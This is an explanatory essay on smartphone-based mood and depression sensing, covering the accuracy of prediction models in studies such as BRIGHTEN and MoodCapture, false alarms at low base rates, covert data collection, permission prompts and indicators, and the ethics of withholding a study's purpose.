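MoodScope, which Robert LiKamwa and colleagues presented in 2013, was one of the first systems to show the gap between models trained on other people's data and models trained on the user's own. It logged communication and app use on the phones of 32 people for two months and estimated each person's average mood for the day. The model built from other people's data was 66% accurate, and accuracy rose to 93% after two months of training on the person's own ratings. Some of that gain probably came from learning each person's usual rating.

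A larger test used data from BRIGHTEN, a fully online trial of depression treatment. *The accuracy of passive phone sensors in predicting daily mood* covers 271 of its participants, all with Android phones, who answered the two-item PHQ-2 every day while an app logged their phone use. The researchers tried to predict the daily scores from the phone data, each person's demographic details and their depressive symptoms at the start.

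The population model did about as well as giving everyone the average score. Its median R², the share of the variation in the scores that a model accounts for, was about 0. Across the whole sample, people who moved around more reported slightly better mood (coefficient −0.04), but the association barely reached statistical significance.

In separate analyses of each person, at least one phone measure had a significant link with daily mood for 13.9% of participants. Personal models that combined the measures had a median AUC above 0.50 for 80.6% of participants, and above 0.80 for 11.8%. GPS measures of movement contributed most.

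The 80.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gives 0.50 and a useless model would score above that for about half of the participants. The phone data therefore contained some information about the moods of many participants, but seldom much. The 11.8% is more striking because, for roughly one person in eight, the model could rank a bad day above a good one at least four times out of five. Identifying those people required daily ratings from everyone.

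These participants had all joined a trial of depression treatment, so the population model's failure is hard to blame on a shortage of low moods in the data, a common explanation in studies of healthy students.

### New countries and different groups

A model may also fail on a different population. For *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) ran the same study with 678 college students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. The students rated only valence, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and sent 329,974 complete reports, about 487 each on average. Their phones recorded activity, steps, location, nearby wireless devices, app use, notifications and screen touches.

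For the simplest test, the team merged the five points into two classes, counting neutral answers as positive. Some earlier studies had dropped neutral answers, but the team thought the model would then do badly with people who felt neither good nor bad. In a second test, they kept neutral as a separate class.

They also varied whose data they used for training. They trained their population models without any data from the test participants, and their hybrid models with some of it, as an app would after its owner had used it for a while.

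| Training data | Data from the tested students in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same country, two classes | Some | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Same country, three classes | Some | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| All eight countries | Some | 0.81 |
| Other countries only | Some | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Other countries only | None | 0.46 to 0.55 |

The models in the last row did no better than chance, so a company that trained a model on students in one country and used it on strangers in another would have learned nothing about their moods. Adding some of the tested students' own data raised the average AUC to between 0.66 and 0.73, and adding data from their country as well raised it further. The 0.98 at the top of the table therefore applies only to a model trained on both kinds of data.

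Part of the reason is that the useful features differed between countries. The one pattern all eight shared was that negative reports grew more common from morning to night. Models for Europe did better than the model trained on all eight countries, while models for Asia did worse. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that students' daily routines are similar across Italy, Denmark and the United Kingdom but differ across China, India and Mongolia. All the participants were students, who have much in common wherever they live, so models trained on them could transfer even less well to night-shift nurses or pensioners.

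Even within one country, the same phone data can indicate lower depression risk in one group and higher risk in another. *Smartphone data may not reliably predict depression risk in diverse groups*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes an AI tool that estimated depression risk from phone data. Heavier phone use in the morning was linked to lower risk among people aged 18 to 25 but higher risk among those aged 65 to 74. More movement was generally linked to lower risk, but it was linked to higher risk among people who had low incomes, received disability support or lacked health insurance. For example, someone who travels across a city between two low-paid jobs may move a lot without feeling any better for it.

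When a link reverses like this, more data of the same kind may not help. A single model with a fixed weight for movement will be wrong about one group, usually the smaller one, because the larger group has more influence on the weight.

### Small studies and new methods

Most of the evidence comes from small studies. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used phones or wearable devices such as smartwatches. It included only studies of diagnosed disorders, so its findings concern mood disorders and related conditions more than everyday mood. The median sample was 60.5 people. Thirty-two studies had fewer than 100 participants, and ten of those had fewer than 50. Nineteen collected data for a week or less, although a depressive episode lasts at least two weeks by definition. Thirty-two used a single device.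 Only one of the 42 tested its model on data from outside the study, a step called external validation.

Studies that use only phones also tend to be small. In the review by Dumas and colleagues, the median study had 52 participants and a quarter of the studies had 26 or fewer, though the largest had more than 18,000. Researchers also validated their results in such different ways that the reviewers found the studies hard to compare.

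Small samples can produce impressive figures by luck. If a study includes eight healthy people and the model correctly identifies all of them as healthy, its measured specificity is 100%. But a model that correctly identifies only 70% of healthy people would get all eight right about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06), and with dozens of small studies under way, some will get this result by chance. The table by Maatoug and colleagues includes a 15-person study of wrist motion sensors with a specificity of 100%.

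Results also change with the choice of measure. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes work in which outgoing calls, the number of different people called and screen time all changed in the one or two weeks before a depressive episode. Before a manic episode, only missed calls and unanswered outgoing calls changed. In a separate analysis, none of the measures of social contact differed significantly between manic and stable weeks, and the findings on depression varied with the measure and the length of time.

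The newest work uses what people type as well as how they type. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), a Columbia University Irving Medical Center press release of 30 September, announced that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could predict from teenagers' phone data that a depressed mood would emerge within days. It describes the models as better than older algorithms. Isaac Treves, the psychiatry researcher who led the study, wants to build the method into an app that steps in before a depressive episode, for example by nudging a teenager towards more positive thoughts.

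A press release is weak evidence of accuracy. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what share of depressed moods the models predicted, how many alarms were false, and whether the test included teenagers whose data was not used to train the models. The planned app would need good results on all three, because it would also send nudges to healthy teenagers.

Related work from the same group shows how much text this method can collect and how easily software can misread it. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* uses data from EARS, a research platform that records what teenagers type in any app on their own phones, including messages and web searches. Unlike TapSense, which discarded the letters, EARS keeps them. Two groups of teenagers at raised risk of suicide, 465 in all, produced more than six million entries.

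The researchers wrote a list of words and phrases that young people use about suicide, and compared it with two existing lists and with GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI. To check the results, trained staff labelled about 225,000 entries by hand. They also read all 8,247 entries that the software had flagged for one of the groups, to separate real expressions of suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration. For example, a teenager who types that homework makes them want to die usually means that they dislike homework. A language model can use the surrounding words to tell the difference, but researchers still need to measure how often it does so correctly.

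### How an accurate test produces mostly false alarms

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when few people have the condition. Suppose a test for depression is right 75% of the time, both for people who are depressed and for people who are not, and someone runs it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 | 225 | 300 |
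| No alarm | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, the test flags 75 of the depressed people and misses 25. It also flags a quarter of the other 900, which is 225 people. Of the 300 people flagged, 75 are depressed, or one in four.

The general formula uses the share of people who have the condition, called the base rate and written p:

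share of alarms that are right = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Here that is 0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.075 / 0.30 = 0.25.

The result depends heavily on p. If only 20 of the 1,000 people are depressed, the same test raises 260 alarms, of which 15 (about one in 17) are right. If 700 are depressed, it raises 600 alarms, of which 525 (seven in eight) are right. Shen and colleagues included a study only if at least 70% of its participants had a mental disorder. A test that seems reliable in such a sample can raise mostly false alarms among ordinary phone owners, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

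The test would have to be much better at clearing healthy people for half of its alarms to be right. Among the original 1,000 people, with sensitivity still at 75%, specificity would have to rise from 75% to about 92%.

Phones can repeat the test every week or every hour, which further complicates accuracy because the errors are not independent. A location model would wrongly classify a person who works from home as withdrawn every week, so waiting for a second or third alarm would not prevent the false result. If the errors were independent, a healthy person with a 25% chance of a false alarm each week would have a 90% chance of at least one in eight weeks (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90), but requiring several alarms in a row would remove most of the false ones.

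### Self-reports as an imperfect yardstick

All of these studies compare a model with participants' own answers, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the answers. *Smartphone Ecological Momentary Assessment and Wearable Activity Tracking in Pediatric Depression* points out that people may misremember how they felt over the previous weeks, and that the accuracy of their memory may depend on their style of thinking and on how ill they are. A depressed person, for example, may remember the past fortnight as worse than it was.

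Momentary assessment reduces this problem but leaves other sources of error, such as participants tapping the middle of the scale to dismiss the notification.

It is also possible to estimate how much random error in the answers could have lowered a result. If r is the correlation between a model's estimates and the self-reports, the correlation with error-free reports would be

r / √reliability

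where reliability is 1 for a questionnaire that people answer with perfect consistency and 0 for one they answer at random. With a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.50. With a reliability of 0.5, it becomes 0.64. But a correlation of zero stays at zero however unreliable the questionnaire is, so random error in the answers cannot account for the population model in BRIGHTEN, whose R² was about 0. The answers were not pure noise either, since personal models predicted some people's answers well.

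The formula does not cover consistent errors. Someone who always hides low moods will rate their mood too high, and a model trained on those ratings will overestimate it too. The model will still look accurate because its estimates are compared with the same inflated ratings.

*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* compares people's own ratings of their depression with a second source of evidence, their video diaries. For two to three weeks, 108 people recorded the diaries and filled in daily questionnaires. Language models rated the depression in the transcripts, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with each person's own ratings from day to day, so the two sets of ratings shared about 20% of their variation. The two measures probably have something in common, but both depend on what the same person chose to say about their day.

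*Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* makes a similar comparison with phone sensors in adolescents with anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, whose therapy encouraged them to become more active. Those who visited more places and spent less time at home reported more activity on a questionnaire, and language models also found more activity in what they wrote. How far they went from home made no difference. These results support using phones to measure activity, which is easier to infer from GPS than feelings are.

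Estimates can also be checked against a clinician's diagnosis, but clinicians too rely on what patients tell them, and two clinicians can disagree about the same patient. For mood in the ordinary sense, a person's own account is still the most direct evidence. If a model's estimate differs from the phone owner's account, the estimate is not independent evidence, because the model was trained on people's accounts of how they felt.

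### Acting on a weak estimate

Low accuracy limits what a careful user can conclude from an estimate, but others may act on it without knowing or caring how accurate it is. If a college contacted everyone the 75% test had flagged, it would approach 225 students who are not depressed and overlook 25 who are. A student wrongly flagged by ordinary screening can explain that they had flu, but one who does not know about the sensing has no reason to offer an explanation.

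Some uses also need very little accuracy. An advertiser could show a product only to the 300 people with an alarm. A quarter of them are depressed, compared with a tenth of the full 1,000, so each ad is two and a half times as likely to reach a depressed person. Showing the ad to the 225 people who aren't depressed costs the advertiser almost nothing.

Poor average results do not protect everyone equally. BRIGHTEN's population model was useless, but phone data predicted mood very well for about one participant in eight once the researchers had that person's ratings. A company whose app already asks people to log their moods would have such ratings. Among people on low incomes, NIMH describes more movement going with higher risk. A model that has learned the opposite, more general pattern would give low risk estimates to some of the people most likely to need help.

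## What makes sensing covert

People can be unaware of when their phones collect data for mood sensing, or that their data is used to infer mood at all. In MoodCapture, a 2024 study of depression, participants knew that an app was photographing their faces but not exactly when. People who use a search engine know that the company receives their queries, but few would expect it to use them to estimate their mood, as the Yahoo Japan team did.

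### Four questions

Four questions about what the phone's owner knows help to tell such cases apart:

- Collection: does the person know that the phone is collecting this data?
- Timing: do they know when?
- Inference: do they know what someone infers from the data?
- Use: do they know who uses the data and the inferences, and for what?

Sensing is covert if the answer to any of these questions is no. A person who does not know about the collection cannot know about the rest, but someone who does know about it may still be unaware of one or more of the other three. For example, a mood diary app might record location all day with the owner's full agreement and display its estimates every evening, but hide the fact that it sells them to an insurer.

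Sensing is often only partly covert. Participants in the early studies on the Beiwe platform had agreed to passive sensing but got no feedback from the passive data. A person in that position may know that researchers study mood in general but not know what the data suggest about their own mood.

Also, an owner who has been told about the sensing may still not know about it. They may have missed a sentence on the ninth page of a privacy policy, or read a consent form carefully in January and forgotten it by March. Continuous sensing is easy to forget. Telling owners that it happens all the time fully answers the question of when it happens, but few people keep that in mind for months.

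### Permission prompts

Android and iOS apps cannot use the camera, microphone or location until the owner agrees to a prompt from the operating system. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems. Android lets the owner refuse, allow access once or allow it from then on. Android's prompt names the resource, such as the camera, but gives no reason for the request. Google does not require developers to explain the request inside the app either, and only recommends an explanation when an app asks again after a refusal. Apple requires developers to write a reason, which iOS displays in the prompt, and rejects apps that leave it out.

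A permission prompt mainly covers data collection. A phone owner who allows an app to use the camera in March may see no further prompt when it takes photographs in June.

Google and Apple have recently been limiting how much a single permission covers. Clifford and Rulhania (2026), in *Redefining Location Privacy*, describe a button in Android 17 that gives an app the phone's precise location for one session, for instance to find a nearby shop. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* quotes a Google manager who presents such changes as a general move towards temporary access. In a forum post about the iPhone, *iOS 27 Health permissions*, a developer objects that the time limit on access to health records covers only what an app can read at first, and that the app keeps everything it collects afterwards, so a 30-day permission grows into a long history if the app stays on the phone.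 The developer also complains of being prompted to review these permissions at about one unlock in five. Such reminders keep owners informed about collection, but people may learn to dismiss them.

### Indicators

Small coloured indicators at the top of a phone's screen show when certain sensors are in use. Apple added them in iOS 14, with green for the camera and orange for the microphone, according to Android Police's *Access Dots brings iOS 14's camera and mic indicators to Android* (2020). Google added camera and microphone indicators in Android 12, released in late 2021, and a location indicator in Android 17.

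According to Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, an icon appears when an app starts using the sensor and then shrinks to a dot. The indicator stays for at least five seconds, or ten for location, even if the app needed the sensor only for an instant. Tapping it shows the app's name.

The indicators cover only non-system apps, so the phone maker's own software can use the camera without one. Clifford and Rulhania write that the new location indicator appears whenever such an app accesses location, but the technical documentation limits it to apps in a "foreground state", which broadly means apps that the owner is actively using or that are doing visible work. An app that logs coordinates every few minutes in the background, as many mood studies require, may therefore trigger no indicator.

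An indicator also helps only if people see it. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023), 122 Android users carried out four tasks on their own phones in simulated versions of popular apps. Everyone first read about the indicators and other new Android features and tried them out. In two tasks, the app used a sensor that the task did not need. For example, while participants posted a tweet, the app appeared to turn on the camera but showed no picture from it.

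Of the 63 people who had the dot on the screen during this task, four correctly reported that the app had used the camera. In a similar task with a music app and the microphone, two of 57 noticed. When the task involved taking a picture, more than 90% knew that the camera was on, with or without a dot. The researchers then showed screenshots to the 59 people who had missed the camera during the tweet. The dot was visible in one, but only six picked it out.

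The apps were simulated, so participants may have worried less about a camera that could not really film them. Most were aged 18 to 24, and older people might notice the dot at a different rate. Still, the participants had just learned about the indicators, which gave them an advantage over most phone owners.

Whether people notice a privacy indicator depends partly on how absorbed they are in what they are doing. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tracked the eyes of 29 university students while an indicator appeared for eight seconds. The students looked at or near the standard indicator for about one second on average during a quiz, and did not look at it during a game. A larger, pulsing disc held their gaze for about two seconds in the quiz and a fifth of a second in the game. If a mood app collected data only during games, players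 would probably miss the indicator.

### What developers declare

Phone owners can read about how their data is used mainly in the app stores. Developers must declare what data their app collects and how they share it, and the stores display these declarations beside the app. Google's form also covers whether the data leaves the phone. Apple and Google look at the declarations when they review an app, but as Radway and colleagues point out, neither company can see what happens on the developer's servers. According to Google's guidance, only the developer has all the information needed to fill in the form.

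An owner therefore has to trust the developer's account of how the data is used. Inferences are even harder to discover, because Android's prompt names only the data. Radway's team, which built a system called Priva-See to infer personal traits from phone data, recommends that phones also warn people what others could infer from the data they share.

### Sensors that need no prompt

Apps can read some sensors without asking the owner. Apple's *Device sensors* lists the accelerometer and gyroscope as needing no description of how an iPhone app will use them, while the camera, microphone, location and step counter all need one. According to Apple's *CMMotionActivityManager*, an app also needs permission to receive the phone's classification of its owner as walking, running or in a vehicle. An iPhone app must therefore ask before it gets the label "walking", but not before it gets the raw readings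 from which it could work out the same thing. Apple warns developers that a single reading may reveal little but a larger set could be sensitive.

Android also lets an app list a phone's sensors and receive readings from them, according to Android Developers, Google's guide for programmers. The guide's sample code reads the ambient light sensor, which could help an app estimate when the owner sleeps. Android limits apps without a special permission to 200 motion readings a second, according to comments in a copy of its source code kept by the e Foundation. The Yahoo Japan team's app was well within that limit, using ten a second.

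Since Android 9, apps have also been unable to receive continuous motion readings in the background unless they run as a foreground service, which normally involves a notification. An ordinary app can therefore read motion freely while it is open, but doing so all day without a notification is harder.

| Data | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | Prompt, and an indicator since Android 12 | Prompt with a reason, and an indicator since iOS 14 |
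| Location | Prompt, and an indicator since Android 17 | Prompt with a reason |
| Raw accelerometer and gyroscope readings | No prompt, up to 200 readings a second | No prompt |
| Ambient light | No prompt | Available through SensorKit, a framework for research, with a prompt |

Motion data can reveal more than people expect. Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors*, wrote a web page that read a phone's motion sensors without asking permission. Their software used the phone's movements to identify which of 50 four-digit PINs a person had typed, and its first guess was right 74% of the time. They also found that people worried less about motion sensors than about better-known ones such as the camera. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones*, showed that an accelerometer, which they called a "zero-permission"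 sensor, picks up enough vibration from the phone's own loudspeaker to identify the gender of the person talking with more than 90% accuracy.

Some of this has changed. On the iPhone, a web page now needs the owner's permission to read motion data, according to *REGRESSION (iOS 26): Motion permissions not propagating to iFrames* (evan, 2025), a bug report about a fault in that prompt. Installed apps still don't need permission for raw readings. The evidence that motion data reveal mood is weaker than the evidence that they reveal PINs. In the ETH Zurich study, predictions of valence from motion data alone were barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Phone owners may have little to fear from the accuracy of such estimates, but they have no simple way to learn that anyone is making them.

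### MoodCapture

*MoodCapture* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at Dartmouth College that was open in most respects but hid part of the timing. The team recruited 181 people across the United States through online advertisements. A clinician interviewed everyone, and the team accepted only people who had major depressive disorder and did not have bipolar disorder, psychosis or active suicidality.

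For 90 days, an Android app prompted participants three times a day to fill in a version of the PHQ-8, rating each of its eight items from 0 to 100. When they reached the item "I have felt down, depressed, or hopeless", the app took a burst of up to five photographs with the front camera.

The study collected photographs openly. When participants first launched the app, it displayed a question about taking "a few photos in the background" to capture their facial expressions while they filled in questionnaires. The stated reason was to better understand their depressive symptoms. The app took no photographs of anyone who answered no. Participants earned $1 for each questionnaire and a $50 bonus for completing at least 90% of them, whether or not they agreed to the photographs. The researchers analysed data from the 177 people who agreed.

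Participants knew that the app would photograph them during questionnaires, but not that it always did so at the same item. They saw no preview of their own face. The only sign that the camera was on was a green dot, which Nepal and colleagues accept some people may not have noticed. Anyone whose phone ran a version of Android older than 12 would not have had the standard dot. The team did not reveal the exact moment because people who know that a camera is on may pose, and the team wanted natural expressions.

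The only secret was which few seconds of a short questionnaire the camera was on, and participants may have found out. In the tweet experiment, about one person in 16 noticed the dot on a single occasion. MoodCapture participants completed an average of 176 questionnaires each over three months, so most would probably have seen it at some point, unless the same people missed it every time. They also had a reason to look, because they knew about the photographs.

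Dartmouth's announcement, *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024), makes the study sound more covert than it was. It states that participants did not know when the app was photographing them and describes the bursts of photos as random, so a reader could easily think the app took photos at any hour of the day.

The researchers were also largely open about what they would infer. They told participants about the study's purpose, methods and expected outcomes, and the consent question mentioned depressive symptoms. But they also used a model that answers questions about pictures to record the lighting, the dominant colour, the objects in the background, the number of people, and whether the person was indoors. They noted, for example, that a pillow might mean the person was lying down. The consent question mentioned facial expressions but not the person's surroundings,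 so someone who agreed to a picture of their face may not have thought about their bedroom.

The team limited access to certain members and stored the photographs securely. It removed 15,063 images that were blurred, had no face in them, or showed children or nudity. Two members had to look at the sensitive images to identify them before they could be deleted. Of the remaining 110,272 images, the software counted two or more people in 531. A partner or friend who appeared in the background was a bystander, a person whose data is captured by someone else's phone. The team asked only participants for consent, so a bystander may well have known nothing about the collection or what followed from it.

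### What the photographs showed

Nepal and colleagues used software to turn each photograph into 709 usable numbers describing features such as gaze direction, head position and facial muscle movement. They trained models to classify a photograph as "depressed" if the person's score on that questionnaire was above 334, the equivalent of 10 on the ordinary PHQ-8, and tested them on people whose photographs were not used in training (leave-subject-out testing).

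The best all-round model was a random forest that used the three-dimensional positions of points on the face. Its balanced accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.52 for a model that used only the person's age, gender and time spent on the questionnaire. The random forest's estimates of the total score were off by 130 points on average, compared with 138 for the simpler model. The random forest worked better for white participants, who made up 84% of the sample.

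The university's announcement gives a figure of 75% accuracy. Two-thirds of the photographs (67%) carried the label "depressed", so a program that gave this answer every time would have had a plain accuracy of 67%. The 0.60 also sets a ceiling. If sensitivity is 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.60 implies a specificity of 0.20, and plain accuracy is then

0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.20 ≈ 0.74

Any lower sensitivity gives a lower result. A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on these photographs could therefore reach about 74% at most, and only by wrongly labelling four out of five of the other photographs "depressed". The 75% probably comes from a different calculation. The announcement also credits the app with detecting depression "before the user even knows something is wrong", but every participant already had a diagnosis, and the labels came from what they had just reported.

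Andrew Campbell, who led the study, said in the announcement that a usable sensor would need 90% accuracy, and thought the technology could reach the public within five years. The product he has in mind would be more covert than the study, because the app would analyse photographs every time the owner unlocked the phone, possibly hundreds of times a day, instead of during three questionnaires. His colleague Nicholas Jacobson would prefer the app to suggest going outside or contacting a friend without explicitly telling people that they may be becoming depressed, because such news could make them feel worse. The owner would then get advice based on an inference that the app did not disclose. However, the researchers want the photographs to stay on the phone, which would make their use much easier to explain.

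### How participants felt about it

At the end of the study, the team asked participants how comfortable they were with the automatic photographs, and 172 answered. About 45% were comfortable, 38% were uncomfortable and 17% were neutral. Those who were uncomfortable gave these reasons:

- They disliked being watched, and one was already "paranoid when it comes to cameras".
- They did not want others to see how they looked, especially when depressed.
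- They feared that the app would photograph them at a bad moment, for example when they were not fully dressed.
- They worried about the security of the images, even though they knew about the protections.
- They could not review, approve or delete pictures during the study, and did not know when the camera was on.

The last reason suggests that not telling people when the photographs were taken had drawbacks even for those who had agreed to be photographed, although the team did not publish how many people gave each reason.

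Participants could have their photographs deleted at the end, and nobody chose to. Nepal and colleagues take this as a sign of trust, which may be right for many participants. But the team already had the pictures by then, and some people may not have thought deletion worth the trouble. Since 38% of the respondents were uncomfortable, the lack of requests is poor evidence that participants were happy with the arrangement.

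### Other cases compared

An earlier Dartmouth study and two invented cases show how the answers can vary. *Using Opportunistic Face Logging from Smartphone to Infer Mental Health* (Wang, Campbell and Zhou, 2015) was part of StudentLife. The invented cases are a weather app that sells motion data and a wellbeing feature that a phone maker switches on by default.

| Case | Collection known? | Timing known? | Inference known? | Use known? |
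|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoodCapture | Yes | To within a questionnaire | Mostly | Mostly |
| 2015 photo study | Yes | To within a questionnaire | Probably | Partly |
| Weather app selling motion data | No | No | No | No |
| Wellbeing feature on by default | Perhaps | No | Only if it displays its estimates | Only if the owner looks it up |

In the 2015 study, an app collected 5,811 photographs of 37 students over ten weeks. Several times a day, the students chose the picture that best matched their mood from a set, then answered a short survey, for example about stress. The researchers told them that the phone would take one photograph at some point between the start of the picture question and the end of the survey. They did not tell the students in advance that it would always be at the moment they chose the picture. The team wanted to compare how people felt with how they looked.

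In StudentLife, much the same part of the timing was hidden as in MoodCapture, but the students had more control afterwards. They could delete any photograph at any time, and two did so. One student turned the photographs off altogether. The study took place in 2013, eight years before Android had a camera indicator, so students could not have used an indicator dot to tell when a photograph was being taken.

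A facial expression program failed on almost all of the photographs, and another could locate the features of the face in only 12.5%. Wang and colleagues found no link between the software's measurements and the students' mental health. They then recruited 20 people to label the pictures by answering questions such as whether the student looked tired or depressed. Students whose photographs more often showed them lying down had higher depression scores at the end of term, with a correlation of 0.51.

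That correlation is less convincing than it looks. The labelling questions had 40 possible answers in total, and the team could compare each with about a dozen scores per student. If it tested every pairing at the usual 5% threshold, it would expect about 24 significant results by chance, and the paper lists 17. The hand labelling also widened the use of the photographs. Students who agreed to let an app take pictures may not have expected a stranger to judge whether they looked depressed.

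Suppose a weather app asks for location to make its forecasts, and the phone's owner agrees. The app also reads the accelerometer whenever it is open and sells the readings to a data broker, a company that trades in personal data. The owner sees no prompt or indicator for the motion data. The developer should disclose the sale in the app store declaration, but the store cannot check the developer's servers. Even an honest developer might not be able to say what will be inferred from the data, because the buyer could decide only later to use it to estimate mood.

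A weather app would collect little motion data because people open it for only a few seconds at a time. A buyer might learn more from location, which has been linked to depression scores. If the developer also sold location data, the owner would know that the app collected it, having agreed to the prompt, but might not know about the sale or any estimate of mood. An app can therefore conceal an inference even when the owner knowingly allowed it to collect the data.

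In the last case, a phone maker adds a feature that estimates its customers' mood from their movement, screen use and sleep, and switches it on in a software update. Phone owners expect the system to read some sensors. Apple notes, for example, that an iPhone uses its accelerometers to detect when someone turns the screen sideways. But owners would not expect the system to estimate their mood, and Android's indicators do not cover system software. An owner who skipped the release notes might never learn of the feature.

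How covert the sensing is depends heavily on what the feature does with its mood estimate. If a message on Sunday evening suggests that the owner has had a low week, it reveals the inference and, belatedly, the data collection. If the feature silently reduces the number of notifications, the owner may never connect the change with their mood. An estimate that stays on the phone has a narrow use, while one sent to the maker's servers could serve other purposes.

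9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reports that Apple now asks permission when some of its own AI features send data to Google's servers. A similar request from a wellbeing feature would settle part of the question of how its data is used, if it also said what the company would do with its mood estimates.

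## Withholding the purpose of a study

Researchers who withhold information from participants usually have a scientific reason, whereas a phone maker that switches on mood sensing in a software update may keep quiet about it for purely commercial reasons. Participants who know what a study is about may act differently, which psychologists call reactivity, and the data would then show how they act under observation.

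### Three ways of not telling

Deception means giving participants false information about a study. Incomplete disclosure means leaving out true information without stating anything false. In authorised deception, participants agree at the start to let the researchers hide or misdescribe the study's purpose. The table applies each term to an invented study that estimates mood from typing.

| Kind | What participants hear at the start | What they believe |
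|---|---|---|
| Deception | The study tests which keyboard layout causes the fewest spelling mistakes | Something false |
| Incomplete disclosure | The study looks at how people type on their phones | Something true that omits mood |
| Authorised deception | The full purpose must wait until the end, and some of the information given now may be wrong | That the researchers are hiding something |

Colorado College's *Deception*, a guide for researchers, places incomplete disclosure and deception on a continuum and treats concealing facts in order to mislead as active deception. By that standard, telling participants that a study is about "how people type" could be deceptive if the researchers chose the phrase to keep them from thinking of mood.

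The notice that participants receive in authorised deception can be brief. The sample wording in the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* begins "For scientific reasons, this consent form does not include complete information". This gives people fair warning, but it may also set them guessing, and a participant who spends three weeks trying to work out the real purpose is unlikely to behave naturally.

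### What mood studies have hidden

No published phone-sensing study of mood appears to have given its participants a false purpose. The well-documented ones disclosed their purpose and at most withheld details of timing. This is partly because most studies need participants to rate their own mood, which reveals what is being studied.

MoodCapture and the earlier Dartmouth photo study hid from participants only the exact moment each photograph was taken. Nepal and colleagues do not mention telling MoodCapture participants at the end of the study when the camera had been on.

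The case for concealing a study's whole purpose is therefore mostly hypothetical in this field. It can be set out in five premises:

1. People who know that researchers are measuring their mood behave differently or give different answers.
2. The difference spoils the data.
3. No open method avoids it.
4. The risk to participants is small.
5. Telling participants the truth afterwards, known as debriefing, repairs the wrong of not telling them before.

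All five have to hold, and they may hold for a small secret but not for a large one.

### Do people change when they know?

Research on phone tracking has found some reactivity, but not much. Toth and Trifonova (2021), in *Somebody's Watching Me*, followed 25 people for two weeks with an Android tracking app. The app could read a log the phone had kept before the app was installed, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour before and after tracking began. App sessions became shorter on average within the first seven days, and use of messaging and social media apps showed a similar pattern. The number of sessions a day did not change. Toth and Trifonova call the effects rather weak and count this in favour of tracking as a method.

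The study had 25 participants and no untracked group for comparison, so it could have missed a small effect, or a change caused by a busy week could have looked like a reaction to the app. It also tested the effect of knowing about tracking, not of knowing its purpose. Participants in the invented typing study would still know that an app was recording their typing. If the recording itself changes their behaviour, a false story about spelling mistakes will not prevent that.

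Harari, Müller and colleagues write in *Smartphone Sensing Methods for Studying Behavior in Everyday Life* that participants are less likely to react to phone sensors because the sensors operate imperceptibly. They support this with earlier work and do not test it themselves. If they are right, the case for concealment is weaker, because participants who have given full consent will also stop noticing the sensors.

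Cameras may be different, since people may pose for them. But MoodCapture, as Nepal and colleagues describe it, had no group that knew when the camera would be on, so it cannot show that withholding the timing made the pictures more natural or the estimates more accurate. The four recruits who did not agree to be photographed could not serve as a comparison, since the study had no pictures of them.

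The team could easily have tested whether posing was a serious problem by telling a random half of the participants which question triggered the camera, then comparing the two halves' faces and answers. With about 88 people in each half, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Detecting smaller effects would have required more people.

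Answers about mood can also change for reasons that hiding a study's purpose does not address. Stone (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, reviews what happens when people answer the same questions many times. In one study, the time 706 adults took to answer fell by 32% over a week. In another, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires. People also tend to report more negative feelings at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. One group found this in four studies, with small to medium effects, and another found a strong effect among several thousand college students, although some evidence conflicts with these findings.

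If reported distress fell in the second week, participants might have relaxed about being observed, but they might equally have become used to the questions or begun answering them more quickly and carelessly. Hiding the purpose would not remove any of these causes, because the questions would stay the same. Stone notes that very few studies have examined whether repeated questions change feelings or behaviour, rather than how people report them.

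### Does the change spoil the data?

Reactivity does not always do much damage. If everyone in a study shortened their phone sessions by 10%, the average would be wrong, but the ranking of participants and the correlation between session length and mood would not change. A model trained on these data would work just as well for people who know they are being tracked.

The damage is greater if the reaction depends on mood. Someone who feels low and knows that the researchers can see how long they stay at home may go for a walk to avoid looking depressed. Their location data will then look most normal in the weeks when their mood is worst, and the model will underestimate the link between location and mood. This is plausible, but Toth and Trifonova did not measure mood, so their results don't show whether it happens.

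The model's intended use also matters. People who install an app to track their own mood know that it is doing so. If knowing changes behaviour, the best training data for such an app come from participants who also know. Data from people who don't know are most useful for estimating the mood of other people who don't know, which is a poor justification for a health study.

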